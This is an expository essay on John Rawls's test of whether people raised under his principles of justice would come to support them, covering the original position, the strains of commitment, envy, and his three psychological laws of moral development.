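# Rawls's Stability Test: Would People Raised Under the Chosen Principles Support Them?

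## The original position and the question it leaves open

The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) built a stability test for principles of justice into his theory. He first worked out which principles people would choose for their society under fair, hypothetical conditions. He then tested the stability of those principles by asking whether people who grew up under them would come to support them. Both steps are in *A Theory of Justice* (1999), the revised edition of his 1971 book.

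Rawls described a society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage. Its members each live better together than they could by their own efforts, but they also compete, because each prefers a larger share of what they produce. They therefore need principles for dividing the benefits and burdens. Rawls looked for principles to govern the "basic structure" of society, by which he meant the constitution and the main economic and social arrangements, such as markets, property law and the family. He began there because people do not choose their starting positions, and these arrangements shape what they can expect from life long before they could have merited anything.

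Rawls hoped to displace utilitarianism, which in its classical form is the view that a society is just when its institutions produce the greatest total satisfaction among its members. Under this view, a large enough gain to many people can in principle make up for taking away the liberty of a few. Utilitarians answer that the gains would hardly ever be large enough in a reasonably advanced society, but Rawls wanted rights that did not depend on that calculation.

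### The choice behind the veil

The original position is an imagined situation in which a group of people, whom Rawls calls the parties, must agree once and for all on the principles that will govern their society. They choose behind a "veil of ignorance", where none of them knows his class, wealth, intelligence, strength, religion or what he wants out of life. The veil prevents them from fitting the principles to their own circumstances. In Rawls's example, a man who knew that he was wealthy might find it rational to propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, and a man who knew that he was poor would most likely propose the opposite.

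In the social contract of John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, people know everything about themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, women, and men without enough property, could rationally give up their equal political rights to get the benefits of government, leaving a small class of propertied men to vote and rule. Rawls's parties cannot use a bargaining advantage as those men do, because none of them knows whether he has one.

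The parties do know general facts about economics, biology and psychology, including how people tend to behave and develop. They also know that, whoever they turn out to be, they will want what Rawls calls primary goods, which are useful for almost any plan of life: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. Each party tries to get as much of these goods as possible, without caring how the others do or envying them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* points out that this is a stipulation about imaginary choosers, not a description of human nature. Rawls gives the parties a list of principles from the history of philosophy, including his own and several kinds of utilitarianism, and they compare the candidates in pairs until one is left that all of them accept.

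### The two principles and average utility

Rawls argued that the parties would choose two principles, which in substance run as follows:

1. Each person has an equal right to the most extensive system of basic liberties that everyone can have together.
2. Social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if they (a) attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and (b) bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged members of society.

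The list of basic liberties includes the right to vote and hold office, free speech, liberty of conscience, freedom from arbitrary arrest and the right to hold personal property, but not the right to own factories and other means of production.

Clause (b) is the "difference principle". Suppose equal pay would leave everyone with 50 units of income. Higher pay for doctors and engineers would draw more people into that work, leaving doctors and engineers with 90 units and the poorest with 60. The difference principle permits this inequality because the poorest have more than they would under equal pay. It would not permit a pay scale that gave doctors 150 and the poorest 55, because the poorest would have more under the first scale.

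The first principle has strict priority over the second, so no gain in income can justify a cut in a basic liberty. Except under extenuating circumstances, a society may not trade some of its political rights for a large economic return, even if its members are willing. Within the second principle, fair opportunity comes before the difference principle, and both come before efficiency and maximizing the sum of advantages.

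The main rival on the list is the principle of average utility, which requires arranging society so that the average well-being of its members is as high as possible. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people behind a veil would choose this principle. He held that someone who doesn't know who he will be should treat every position as equally likely. In a society of n people with levels of well-being u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, his expected well-being is then the average, (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n. A chooser who only wants the best prospects for himself will therefore pick the society with the highest average.

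Rawls replied that the parties should be more cautious and use the "maximin" rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is a poor general rule for decisions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample from Rawls himself. Suppose one bet pays either nothing or 1,000, and another pays either a thousandth or 1. Maximin favours the second bet because its worst outcome is better by a thousandth. Rawls still thought the rule suits the original position, because three conditions hold there. The parties have little or no basis for estimating the odds, they care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that his principles guarantee, and the other options include outcomes that nobody could accept. The choice is also final. Rawls argued that someone who would stake his freedom of religion on an uncertain chance of other benefits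 does not know what it is to have a religious conviction.

Rawls later said that the second and third conditions matter most, and they hold more plainly for liberties than for money. People could not accept a society that persecutes their religion, but they might tolerate one in which the poorest have 55 when they could have had 60. In the preface to the revised edition, dated 1990, Rawls granted that the case for the difference principle is less evident than the case for the principles ranked above it and will probably never have the same force. He said that if he were writing the book again, he would argue for the difference principle separately, against a mixed view that keeps equal liberty and fair opportunity but replaces the difference principle with average utility.

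### Fit with considered judgments

Rawls uses the original position, an imagined agreement, to work out which principles of justice follow from conditions he thinks people already accept. One such condition is that nobody should profit from the luck of birth when choosing the principles. Somebody who rejects the conditions has no reason to care about the result. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract binds no one, but Rawls did not mean the agreement to create obligations.

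Rawls compared the result with considered judgments rather than treating it as proof, even for those who accept the conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains these as the judgments people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. Rawls expects his readers to be confident, for example, that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. Most people are much less sure about the right distribution of wealth, and there they may look to a principle for guidance. When a principle and a judgment conflict, one may either change the description of the original position so that it yields a different principle or give up the judgment. Rawls called the state in which principles and judgments fit each other "reflective equilibrium". A new case or argument can upset it, and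 even the firmest judgments are fixed only provisionally.

### Support from the people who live under the principles

A principle can pass all of these tests and still fail among the people who have to live with it. For example, the founders of a small town might choose a rule of inheritance behind a veil of ignorance. When someone dies, everything he owned goes into a common fund, and every young person in the town receives an equal share at twenty-one. None of the founders knows whether he will be the child of the mill owner or of a man who owns nothing. The equal share is far more than the poorest would otherwise get, so the cautious founders vote for the rule. Founders who go by average welfare vote for it too, because money does more for people who have little than for people who have plenty. The rule also fits a judgment many people hold on reflection, that nobody deserves to have rich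 parents.

Thirty years later, the miller's daughter knows who she is, and she has worked in the mill since she was twelve. She follows the founders' argument and finds no mistake in it, but she still feels that the town is about to rob her. The year before he dies, her father sells her the mill for a single coin. Other families do the same with their houses and land. The fund shrinks, and the young people who were counting on it begin to wonder why they should be honest about their own small savings. The founders had reasoned correctly about the size of the shares, but they had not asked what sort of people would grow up under the rule or what those people would be attached to.

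Rawls conceded that nobody literally chooses to enter a society, since each person is born into a particular position in one. He claimed only that a society satisfying his principles comes as close as a society can to a voluntary scheme, because its members can tell one another that they would have agreed to its terms under fair conditions. The miller's daughter can also say that she would have agreed to the inheritance rule under fair conditions, but that does not make her hand over the mill. Rawls's principles could face the same problem, because the doctors who earn 90 under the difference principle know that they are doctors and that the steeper scale would have paid them 150.

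For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two social contracts in the theory. The hypothetical parties make one, and the other holds among the citizens of what Rawls calls a well-ordered society, in which everyone accepts the same principles of justice, knows that the others accept them, and knows that the main institutions satisfy them. The parties can agree on a principle only if it is likely that real people, with ordinary human psychology, could also accept it and act on it. Rawls's parties know the general facts of psychology, so they can look further ahead than the founders of the town did. Rawls waits until the last third of his book to explain most of what those facts are and what follows from them.

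Part One of *A Theory of Justice*, "Theory", contains the original position and the argument for the two principles. In Part Two, "Institutions", Rawls applies the principles to constitutional liberties, economic distribution and civil disobedience. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this part checks whether the principles fit considered judgments. For example, most people think that hard work deserves a reward, while Rawls held that nobody deserves the talents or the social position he starts life with. Rawls accepted a limited version of the common judgment, that people are entitled to the rewards their work brings them under fair institutions, but he rejected desert as an independent standard for deciding whether the institutions are fair.

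Part Three, "Ends", is about the people who would live under the principles. Its three chapters cover what is good for a person, how a sense of justice (a settled desire to act as the principles require) develops in someone who grows up under just institutions, and whether that desire is good for the person who has it. Rawls was looking for stability, the tendency of just institutions to produce enough support to keep themselves just. In his original preface, he warned that readers who skipped this part risked misunderstanding the theory. Some of his best-known critics largely skipped it, and Rawls later found a serious flaw in it, which he tried to repair in *Political Liberalism* (1993).

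The chosen principles therefore face two checks. The first is whether they fit the considered judgments of whoever is now weighing the theory. The second is whether members of the imagined society would support them after growing up in it. A principle can pass either check and fail the other. The inheritance rule passes the first, at least for anyone who thinks that nobody deserves rich parents, but fails the second. A caste system might do the reverse. Rawls imagines a society whose members by and large accept its principles and whose officials apply them evenly, although an outsider finds the principles odious, and he adds that a slave or caste society could, without contradiction, be run this consistently. If the lower castes had learned from childhood that they deserved their place, such a society might have all the support it needed, but that support would not make it just.

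## What Rawls means by stability and when the test applies

The inheritance rule in the imaginary town failed because the miller's daughter understood the argument for it but had no wish to obey it. In a well-ordered society, where everyone openly shares the same principles, people want to follow them. Rawls calls their desire to act justly strong and "normally effective", so someone with a sense of justice might still cheat on his taxes in one bad year.

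Rawls called a conception of justice (a set of principles and the grounds for them) stable if people who live under institutions that satisfy it tend to acquire a sense of justice and want to do their part in maintaining those institutions. He imagined a society with such institutions lasting for generations, so its children have to acquire this desire as they grow up.

### Equilibrium and disturbance

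Rawls took the terms "equilibrium" and "stability" from the general study of systems. A system is in equilibrium when its state will persist indefinitely unless something outside disturbs it. The equilibrium is stable if, after a disturbance, forces inside the system tend to bring it back, and unstable if the first movement sets off larger ones. A marble resting at the bottom of a bowl comes back after a nudge, while a marble resting on top of an upturned bowl rolls away.

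To apply these terms to a society, Rawls has to specify what belongs to the system, which of its features matter, and what laws govern how it changes from one state to the next. His system is the basic structure of a well-ordered society, which he treats as a self-contained national community. The features that matter are whether the basic structure is just and whether people act justly. The laws are psychological laws about how people form attachments and moral feelings.

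The miller's sale of his mill for a single coin was a small disturbance in the town, but his neighbours copied him, and each new sale made the next more likely. If the neighbours had been indignant and the daughter ashamed, the mill might have ended up back in the common fund. Rawls expected some people to break the rules even in a just society, and he thought their guilt would tend to restore the arrangement.

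For Rawls, a society is stable enough for practical purposes if it recovers from ordinary disturbances in a reasonable time, or never moves far from where it was. It does not have to recover from every shock. Rawls admitted these definitions are vague.

Stability is also a matter of degree. Rawls compared conceptions of justice by how strong a sense of justice people acquire under each, and by how strongly its institutions tempt them to act unjustly. The town's founders could have taught children what the fund had done for the poorest families, which might have made them more willing to pay in. Or they could have let heirs keep a mill and pay its value into the fund over twenty years. The miller's daughter would then have had much less reason to cheat, even if she cared no more about the fund than before.

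### What has to last

Rawls expected a just society to change its institutions from time to time. He called it stable if the institutions stayed just, or nearly so, through those changes. In a footnote he says that his concept is really "quasi-stability", where only some features of a system return to their earlier values after a disturbance. In a well-ordered society, these features are the justice of the institutions and the sense of justice that people need to keep them just.

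Suppose a country has fair schools until its farms mechanize and the jobs move to the cities. Village children now get a worse start than city children. Voters think this is unfair, so over the next thirty years parliament closes half the village schools, pays for boarding places, and replaces the land tax with an income tax. Although its schools and taxes have changed greatly, the country is still stable in Rawls's sense, because its citizens noticed an injustice and corrected it.

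Rawls was interested in societies that are "stably just", as Weithman (2010) puts it in *Why Political Liberalism?*, a study of how Rawls's theory changed. Weithman uses "state stability" for a different condition, which requires regular compliance with the law and no significant change in the borders or the structure of government except by constitutional means. A state can meet this condition however unjust its laws are, and totalitarian states have done so for considerable periods. A police state might keep the same borders and ruling party for sixty years, with hardly any crime, but it has no justice to preserve. Even its own official principles would probably fail Rawls's test, since the party needs informers and prisons to get people to follow them.

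In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), a late restatement of his theory, Rawls wrote that stability in his sense is a property of a conception of justice, and that the stability of a scheme of institutions is a different, though related, topic. The two are easy to confuse. Weithman complained that Klosko's criticisms of Rawls concerned political regimes, when Rawls had been writing about a conception of justice, and Klosko (2015) responds to that complaint.

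Stability also differs from popularity. A government that is popular during a boom may lose its supporters when wages fall, but citizens with a sense of justice may keep paying a tax for other people's schools even if they grumble about it. Agreement at the start doesn't guarantee stability either, since every founder of the town voted for the inheritance rule and their children still brought it down.

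### Inherent and imposed stability

A society could also stay just for a long time because its people fear the police. Weithman calls this kind of stability "imposed". Stability is "inherent" when the just institutions themselves lead people to want to keep them just.

Rawls's main example of imposed stability comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes thought that people would be better off if they all kept fair terms of cooperation, but that they would not do so on their own. He therefore proposed a sovereign with the power to punish anyone who broke the terms. In an early paper, Rawls described this sovereign as an agency added to an unstable system so that people no longer gain by failing to do their part while others do theirs.

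Weithman shows the difference with a problem from game theory. Two gunners hold exposed posts in front of a city. If both stay, they have an even chance of being captured. If one runs, he gets home, and the other has a 90 per cent chance of being killed. If both run, their chance of capture is 70 per cent. Each gunner does better by running, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they both stayed than if they both ran. Their commander could make the penalties for desertion so severe that each gunner would do better to stay. Or the army could bring its soldiers up in a code of honour, so that each comes to think a life under the code is the better life for him, as long as the others live by it too. Rawls wanted to show that just institutions can do something like the second.

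Police and prisons are part of a society's basic structure, so if every stabilizing force inside that structure counted as inherent, Hobbes's society would stabilize itself just as Rawls's does. Weithman therefore counts only the institutions that carry out the principles of distributive justice and those through which people learn the principles. This excludes prisons that a society builds because these institutions cannot win support. Rawls wrote only of "forces within the system", so this boundary is Weithman's reconstruction, but the contrast with Hobbes depends on some such boundary. Rawls's society may still have prisons. On Weithman's reading, they reassure people who are already willing to act justly that others will do the same, whereas Hobbes's sovereign has to make people willing.

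### Publicity and the Noble Lie

The parties in the original position assume that everyone will know the principles they choose and will know that everyone else accepts them. Rawls calls this the publicity condition. The parties therefore have to judge principles by what would happen if everyone had this knowledge, not just by what would happen if everyone obeyed. People could all follow a rule without knowing that others do, and the rule might work well only until they found out.

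In the *Republic*, Plato proposed that the rulers of a city tell its citizens a story, later called the Noble Lie. In it, the god who made them mixed gold into the people fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron and bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. If everyone believed this, they might stay contentedly in their places for centuries. But a farmer who learned that the rulers had made it up would lose his reason for obeying them, so the arrangement could not last if people generally knew the grounds for it.

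Rawls rules out Plato's Noble Lie because his parties consent to principles in the light of true general beliefs about human beings and their place in society, and because he holds that a conception of justice must be justified by the conditions of life as people know it. He also rules out preaching a religion that one does not believe, as the Grand Inquisitor does in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, to preserve a society that could not survive without it. A caste society has the same fault if its lowest members accept their place because of a false story about their birth.

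Weithman classes both the Noble Lie and a single religion for the whole society as imposed sources of stability, even though shared beliefs work through people's own minds and may seem to need no threats. He doubts that everyone would go on believing either of them voluntarily. Rawls observed that the medieval church needed the Inquisition to preserve a shared faith.

The publicity condition also rules out a reply utilitarians might make. Suppose average well-being would be 10 in a society that publicly accepted the principle of average utility, and 12 in one that publicly accepted Rawls's two principles, perhaps because the poorest people would find it easier to respect themselves. A utilitarian might say that society should then teach the two principles, because doing so would maximize average utility. Rawls answers that the parties are choosing the principles that citizens will publicly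 accept and use, so if the parties want citizens to accept the two principles, those are the principles they have chosen.

### The strains of commitment

The parties use their knowledge of psychology even while they are choosing principles. They have to reach an agreement, and Rawls thinks that a person who agrees in good faith must intend to keep his word and have reason to believe that he can, even if things turn out as badly as they might. A bet doesn't require this, since a person can place one while planning to escape the result if he loses. The parties therefore cannot agree to some gambles that would be rational to take. Rawls calls the difficulty of living with a bad result the "strains of commitment".

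Rawls uses the strains of commitment to argue against the principle of average utility. Suppose average utility is highest in a society that keeps one person in ten in bondage, so that Harsanyi's chooser would pick it. A party who agreed to this would be promising to spend his life in bondage if he turned out to be one of those people, because others gained more from it than he lost. Rawls doubts that anyone could make such a promise in good faith. Nobody has to make it under his two principles, because they give the basic liberties priority.

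Losing one's liberty is only one source of the strains. The principle of utility can also require people who are already badly off to accept still lower prospects over their whole lives because others will gain more. Rawls called this an extreme demand. People often make sacrifices for those they love, but he did not think a society could count on all its members to feel that way about strangers.

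Rawls lets the parties assume that everyone will comply with whatever principles they choose. He meant this assumption to make them more careful. They will have to keep the agreement, so they must not agree to anything that people could not keep or could keep only with great difficulty.

Rawls conceded that his own principles might require large sacrifices from some people, such as those who have lived off clearly unjust institutions. He replied that these people will know they could not have kept their position anyway. This reply is somewhat hasty, because knowing that a loss was inevitable does not always make it easier to bear. His comparison of the worst outcomes is more convincing. A person who does badly under the two principles still has his liberties, and under average utility he might not. The comparison is much closer if the rival is the mixed view, which also guarantees the liberties,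 because the unlucky person then loses some income, and many people could accept that.

The reference entry *Strains of commitment* (2015) connects this argument with the later check for stability. Choosing principles that people are unlikely to stay true to is a fault in the choice itself, because it shows too little commitment to treating others justly. People who grow up under such principles also will not come to support them for good reasons, and whatever stability the society has will come largely from coercion, alienation and mistaken beliefs.

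### A forecast in the second half of the argument

Rawls divides the argument from the original position into two parts. In the first, the parties ignore envy, spite, the will to dominate and any unusual aversion to risk, and provisionally choose principles. In the second, they ask whether people who grew up under those principles would acquire a sense of justice strong enough to hold out against such feelings. Rawls later explained that the choice comes first because how envious or spiteful people are depends partly on the institutions they live under. The parties cannot estimate this until they have some principles and can work out what institutions would follow.

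The difference principle shows why the second part matters. In theory it permits an enormous gap between rich and poor in return for a small gain to the poor. Under it, a pay scale that gave doctors 5,000 and the poorest 61 would be better than one that gave doctors 90 and the poorest 60. A party who feels no envy prefers 61 to 60, but a real person with 61 might find the gap so humiliating that he would give up some of his own income to reduce the doctors' income. Rawls thought envy excusable when a person's position wounds his self-respect so badly that nobody could reasonably expect him to feel otherwise. He argued that envy would not become a serious problem in a society that satisfied his principles, because everyone would have equal rights, the actual gaps would probably be moderate, and people would mostly compare themselves with others in their own groups and associations.

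The parties forecast whether the principles would be stable, using general facts of psychology. They do this before the society exists and without knowing which society they belong to, so they cannot ask its members anything. A poll of people alive today would not settle the question either, because they grew up under other institutions, and the forecast is about people who will have lived under the chosen principles since childhood.

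Rawls's prediction that people raised under his principles would support them could be wrong. He called the psychological questions "rather speculative", but he wanted his account of moral learning to be true and to fit existing knowledge, so evidence about how people develop could count against it.

### How much the test weighs

Rawls seems to say two different things about a conception of justice that fails the stability test. He writes that a conception is "seriously defective", however attractive on other grounds, if human psychology would keep people from acquiring the desire to act on it. In the next paragraph he writes that the criterion of stability is "not decisive".

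Stability seems to be more than a tie-breaker for Rawls. He calls an unstable conception of justice seriously defective, however attractive it is otherwise, and it would be odd to say this if stability mattered only between conceptions that were equal in every other respect. The tie-breaker reading does have some support, since Rawls says that the parties will adopt the more stable scheme if other things are equal, and that he has already presented the main grounds for his principles by the time he turns to psychology.

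Others might treat stability as a necessary condition, so that no unstable conception of justice could be the right one. Rawls came close to this in *Justice as Fairness*. He rejected the idea that a philosopher first finds sound principles and then looks for ways to make other people go along with them, using penalties if necessary. He wrote that a liberal conception like his is not reasonable in the first place unless it wins support by addressing each citizen's reason. The philosopher G. A. Cohen denied that stability has any bearing on what justice is.

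Rawls had not gone so far in *A Theory of Justice*. He says that if all the available principles carried similar risks, the parties would have to set the strains of commitment aside. If bearable strains were a necessary condition, the parties could not drop it just because every candidate failed it. His example of a theory that ignores stability is also fairly mild. Some readers thought that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, combined it with the view that people pursue only their own interests. If both views were true, nobody could have a sense of justice, and a legislator could only arrange matters so that selfish people happened to do what was best for everyone. Rawls found this combination unusual and instructive, but he did not call it incoherent. By "not decisive" he may have meant only that such a theory is still a moral theory.

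The wording of *A Theory of Justice* best fits a test that can reopen the choice. If the forecast goes badly, Rawls says, the parties must reconsider the conception they adopted. They would return to the list, look for a conception that would be better overall, and keep the unstable one only if its rivals were worse. If envy had made the conception unstable, for example, they might have kept the equal liberties and looked for an income rule that limited the gap between the doctors and the poorest. If the forecast goes well enough, the choice stands, even if some rival would be a little more stable. Rawls wrote that his own conception "need only be stable enough" and did not claim that it was the most stable of all.

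## How people raised under just institutions would come to support them

Rawls's parties have to predict how children will turn out, so he needed an account of how a small child, who cares nothing about justice, becomes an adult who does. In *A Theory of Justice* he gave one for the special case of a child who grows up in a society that already satisfies his two principles.

Rawls drew on two older accounts of moral learning. Hume and the utilitarians after him held that people often lack a motive to do right, so parents and others have to supply one through praise, blame, affection and punishment, starting before the child can understand the reasons. Freud held a similar view and thought that the conscience children acquire this way is likely to be harsh. In the more hopeful tradition of Rousseau, Kant and the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, children have a natural sympathy with others,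 which grows into moral feeling as they learn to see things from other people's positions.

Rawls thought both accounts of moral learning contained much truth. He agreed with the first that children acquire new motives, and with the second that they do so in stages as their understanding grows. The choice between them matters for stability because an adult who thinks her parents merely drilled her conscience into her may want to be rid of it.

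### From parents to principles

Suppose a girl called Ruth grows up in Rawls's well-ordered society. Her parents love her, and they show it by looking after her and enjoying her company. Rawls holds that Ruth comes to love them because she can see that they love her. Her love is a new desire, rather than a show of fondness meant to get her things she already wanted. Rawls guessed at some of the steps that lead to it: because her parents' affection doesn't depend on how well she behaves, she gains a sense of her own worth, trusts them, and tries things she would otherwise be afraid to try.

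At four, Ruth cannot judge whether her parents' rules are good. When they tell her not to take her brother's sweets, the rule may seem arbitrary, but she mostly obeys because she trusts them and wants to be like them. If she takes the sweets anyway, she is inclined to own up and make peace. Rawls calls this stage the morality of authority. He admits that guilt in a small child is hard to tell apart from fear of punishment or of losing her parents' love. He thinks this stage fails when parents are unloving, break their own rules, or rely on threats and hitting.

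At eleven, Ruth has reached the stage Rawls calls the morality of association. She plays in a football team and learns what the others expect of a goalkeeper, just as she has learned what people expect of a classmate or a sister. She has to work out what other people want from what they say and how they look, but a swindler needs the same skill, so it cannot be what makes her fair. Rawls thinks she becomes fair because she sees the other girls keeping to the rules and turning up for practice, plainly meaning to do their part, and comes to like and trust them. If she misses a match to go swimming, she apologizes and tries to make up for it. She also finds it harder to be angry when somebody else misses one. An older player who is both skilful and fair may make her want to be that sort of person.

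The morality of association can last well into adult life. At twenty, Ruth may understand the principles of justice perfectly but still follow them mainly because she wants her friends and neighbours to think well of her.

By thirty she drives a bus. She went to a good public school, and a public hospital treated her father when he fell ill. She realizes that her society's institutions have been good for her and the people she loves, and she wants to keep them going. She now wants to be a just person, much as she once wanted to be a good goalkeeper. She would feel guilty about cheating on her taxes, even though nearly everyone she cheated would be a stranger. Rawls calls this last stage the morality of principles. He needs it because "no citizen is a friend to all," and a country is too large for friendship to hold it together.

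Ruth still cares about her friends at this stage. She would feel worse about cheating one of them than about cheating a stranger, and Rawls thinks she would be right to, since betraying a friend is the greater wrong. She would also support reforms that help people her society has treated unfairly, even if she gained nothing from them.

Rawls agreed that it would be odd for people to become attached to a principle that had no purpose. He compared a desire to do right for no further reason to a preference for tea over coffee, which nobody should use as a basis for running a society. Ruth, however, can say that her principles protect people's interests and that everyone could accept them from a fair starting point.

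### The three laws and reciprocity

Rawls summed up this development in three psychological laws, by which he meant tendencies that hold when other things are equal:

1. If family institutions are just, and parents love their child and show it by caring for her good, she comes to love them.
2. If she has formed such attachments, and a social arrangement is just and everyone knows that it is, she comes to like and trust the others in it as they evidently do their part.
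3. If she has formed both kinds of attachment, and society's institutions are just and everyone knows that they are, she acquires a sense of justice as she recognizes that she and those she cares for benefit from them.

Each law begins with a condition about justice, which is unusual in psychology. The sociologist George Homans had suggested laws without one, for example that equals who deal with each other more often come to like each other more. Rawls thought such laws would not explain much. If Ruth's coach had picked his own daughter for every match, more practice would not have made Ruth fonder of either of them.

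These conditions keep the theory from predicting that people will support whatever they grow up with. They also make the theory harder to test, because a utilitarian can put his own idea of a just institution into the same psychological laws. Rawls accepted this, saying that his account of moral learning presupposes that his theory of justice is at least plausible, and that people with a different theory would favour a different account. The comparison between theories then depends on whose version of the laws describes people better.

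Rawls thought all three laws rest on reciprocity, "a tendency to answer in kind." People care about those who evidently care about them. This is more than learning by reward, because Ruth responds to what she thinks the other girls intend as well as to what she gets from them. Rawls called the tendency a deep psychological fact. He argued that a community would soon dissolve if people came to dislike those who treated them fairly.

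The three laws also strengthen one another. If Ruth is sure of her own worth and trusts the people around her, she is more likely to be a loving parent, and her children will start with the same advantage. Rawls therefore expected support for just institutions to grow over time, up to some limit.

### The comparison with utilitarianism

In section 76 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls asked whether people would come to support the principle of utility in the same way. He granted that he should ideally have compared his principles with every rival, but he considered only this one.

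Ruth's wages can show what is at stake. Under the difference principle, doctors earned 90 and the poorest workers 60, although a steeper scale would have given them 150 and 55. If there are equal numbers of each and income is a fair measure of well-being, the average is 75 on the first scale and 102.5 on the second. A society that maximizes average utility picks the second, and Ruth gets 55. Rawls's argument then runs roughly as follows:

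1. People acquire a stronger sense of justice when others show an unconditional concern for their good.
2. Citizens who uphold the two principles show this concern for Ruth, because they refuse to override her claims for the sake of a larger total.
3. Citizens who uphold the principle of utility count her well-being equally with everyone else's, but they will let her lose whenever others gain enough.
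4. Ruth therefore has little reason to answer in kind when the doctors support the principle of utility. She will want to follow it only if she sympathizes strongly with the people who gain.
5. Sympathy of that strength is rarer and weaker than reciprocity.
6. The sense of justice would therefore be weaker in a utilitarian society, especially among those who lose out.

Rawls added that people who lose out in this way also tend to lose self-esteem, which makes them less able to sympathize with others. Utilitarianism would then weaken the sympathy it depends on. He also thought his own principles were easier to understand and apply. Ruth can tell when the government bans her newspaper, but she would find it very hard to tell whether the ban raised average well-being.

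The fifth step is a claim about human psychology, and Rawls offered little evidence for it. He suggested that it fits evolutionary theory. He thought natural selection would tend to limit real self-sacrifice to relatives and small groups, while the ability to keep fair terms with others would be useful much more widely. He cited the biologist Robert Trivers, who had recently distinguished altruism from reciprocal altruism. But Rawls offered this evolutionary argument as a conjecture and did not make his theory depend on it.

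A utilitarian can accept most of Rawls's psychology and still reject his conclusion. If people support institutions that look after them and turn against those that don't, a legislator who wants the highest average well-being has to take this into account. She will probably guarantee Ruth's liberties and a decent minimum income, because humiliated people are unhappy and an unstable society is bad for nearly everyone. Ruth will live among people who follow these public rules, and she will benefit when they do. She can reciprocate without adding up anyone's well-being.

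John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought that as civilization advanced, people would come to want only those benefits that others shared in. Rawls cited this in support of his own view, arguing that Mill had described a desire to act on something like the difference principle without noticing that it was not the principle of utility. But Mill could have been describing how people would feel under the rules that utility recommends.

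Rawls's best answer comes from the publicity condition. In a society that openly accepts the principle of utility, Ruth knows why she has her guaranteed income. She also knows that her fellow citizens would take it away if doing so came to produce more utility, and that they would think themselves right to do so. Knowing this might destroy her trust in them. How much her trust would suffer depends on how likely such a change is. If protecting freedom of religion will reliably produce the most utility, for instance, a religious minority may feel quite safe. People also seem to trust hospitals that treat emergency patients in whatever order will save the most lives, although any of them might have to wait as a result. They may trust this rule because they expect it to benefit them as often as it benefits others, which is itself a kind of reciprocity. Ruth cannot expect that from a pay scale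 that leaves her at the bottom all her life.

Rawls has a similar difficulty with the doctors. Under the difference principle, each of them gives up 60 so that Ruth can have 5 more, and a doctor may wonder what he gets in return. Rawls could reply that the doctor still has 90, when equal pay would have given him 50, and that he owes this to a scheme in which Ruth cooperates. A doctor who compares his 90 with equal pay may be satisfied, but one who compares it with 150 will think he is making a sacrifice. Rawls's argument is therefore stronger for the basic liberties, which everyone receives, than for the difference principle.

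### Envy

Ruth might agree that the doctors' higher pay is fair, and even that she gains from it, and still hate them for having it. Rawls treated such envy as a separate danger. He defined it as hostility towards people who have more, even when their advantage takes nothing from us. An envious person is willing to give up something of her own if that leaves the others with less.

Rawls distinguished envy from resentment, which is a moral feeling. If Ruth resents the doctors, she must be ready to explain what is unfair about their pay, but she can envy them simply because they are better off. He was mainly concerned with poorer people's general envy of richer people. Someone who loses a job or a lover to a rival may envy that rival in any society, and Rawls saw no reason why such envy should be worse in the one he proposed.

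Rawls thought three conditions make outbreaks of envy likely: people doubt their own worth and their ability to do anything worthwhile, they often encounter painful reminders of their position, and they see no way to feel better except by making the better-off worse off. He relied on equal rights to protect self-respect, and added that nobody in the society he described would think the rich were morally more deserving.

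Rawls expected people to compare themselves mostly with others in their own groups. This is a little awkward for him, because it makes his society more stable the less its members notice how other groups live. It is consistent with the publicity condition, which covers the principles and the grounds for them, so Ruth need not know what her doctor spends on holidays. But if she began to see the doctors' houses every day, one protection against envy would weaken, even though the principles had not changed. Rawls also said very little about the third condition, writing only that his society would offer people constructive alternatives to envy as much as any other society would.

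Many readers, including Weithman, have treated Rawls's problem of stability as a collective action problem like that of the two gunners, in which each person is tempted to let the others do the work or fears that they won't do it. Manolatos (2018), in *Rawlsian Stability and the Hazards of Envy*, argued that envy is a different problem and needs a different solution. A tax cheat wants more for himself, while an envious person may accept less so long as the doctors lose too. Assuring her that the doctors pay their taxes would not help, because she never thought they were cheating.

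Weithman had given envy a smaller part in the theory. On his reading, people who don't need wealth to respect themselves have less to gain by cheating, so the absence of envy helps to show that acting justly is good for the person who does it. Manolatos accepted that it may help in this way, but pointed out that in *Justice as Fairness* Rawls still required the parties to check that citizens would not act from envy and spite, even though he no longer tried to show that being just is part of every citizen's good. This is good evidence that Rawls regarded envy as a danger in its own right.

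It also changes what the parties should do if the forecast is bad. Better tax inspectors can deal with free riders, but not with envy. To prevent envy, the parties might have to reconsider strict equality, which would leave Ruth with 50 and nobody to envy. Rawls thought they would not need to. He wanted people to get their standing from equal citizenship, which everyone can have in full, rather than from income, where one person's standing can rise only if another's falls.

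### Evidence from children

Rawls took his contrast between the morality of authority and the later stages from Piaget's *The Moral Judgment of the Child*. He also drew on the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who had divided moral development into six stages. Rawls thought his morality of association covered roughly Kohlberg's stages three to five. He did not claim that the stages were innate, and he left open what principles a person would hold at the end. A child could go through all of them and become a utilitarian, so even if Kohlberg was right about the order of the stages, this would not show that people become more attached to Rawls's principles than to the principle of utility.

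Later experiments bear more directly on reciprocity. In Dunfield and Kuhlmeier's *Intention-Mediated Selective Helping in Infancy* (2010), two women each failed to give a toy to a 21-month-old child. One tried to hand it over but could not, and the other was unwilling. When the children could later help one of the two, they tended to choose the woman who had tried. They had received nothing from either woman, so they seem to have been responding to what each meant to do, as Rawls's laws would suggest. However, handing someone a toy is very different from wanting to uphold a constitution.

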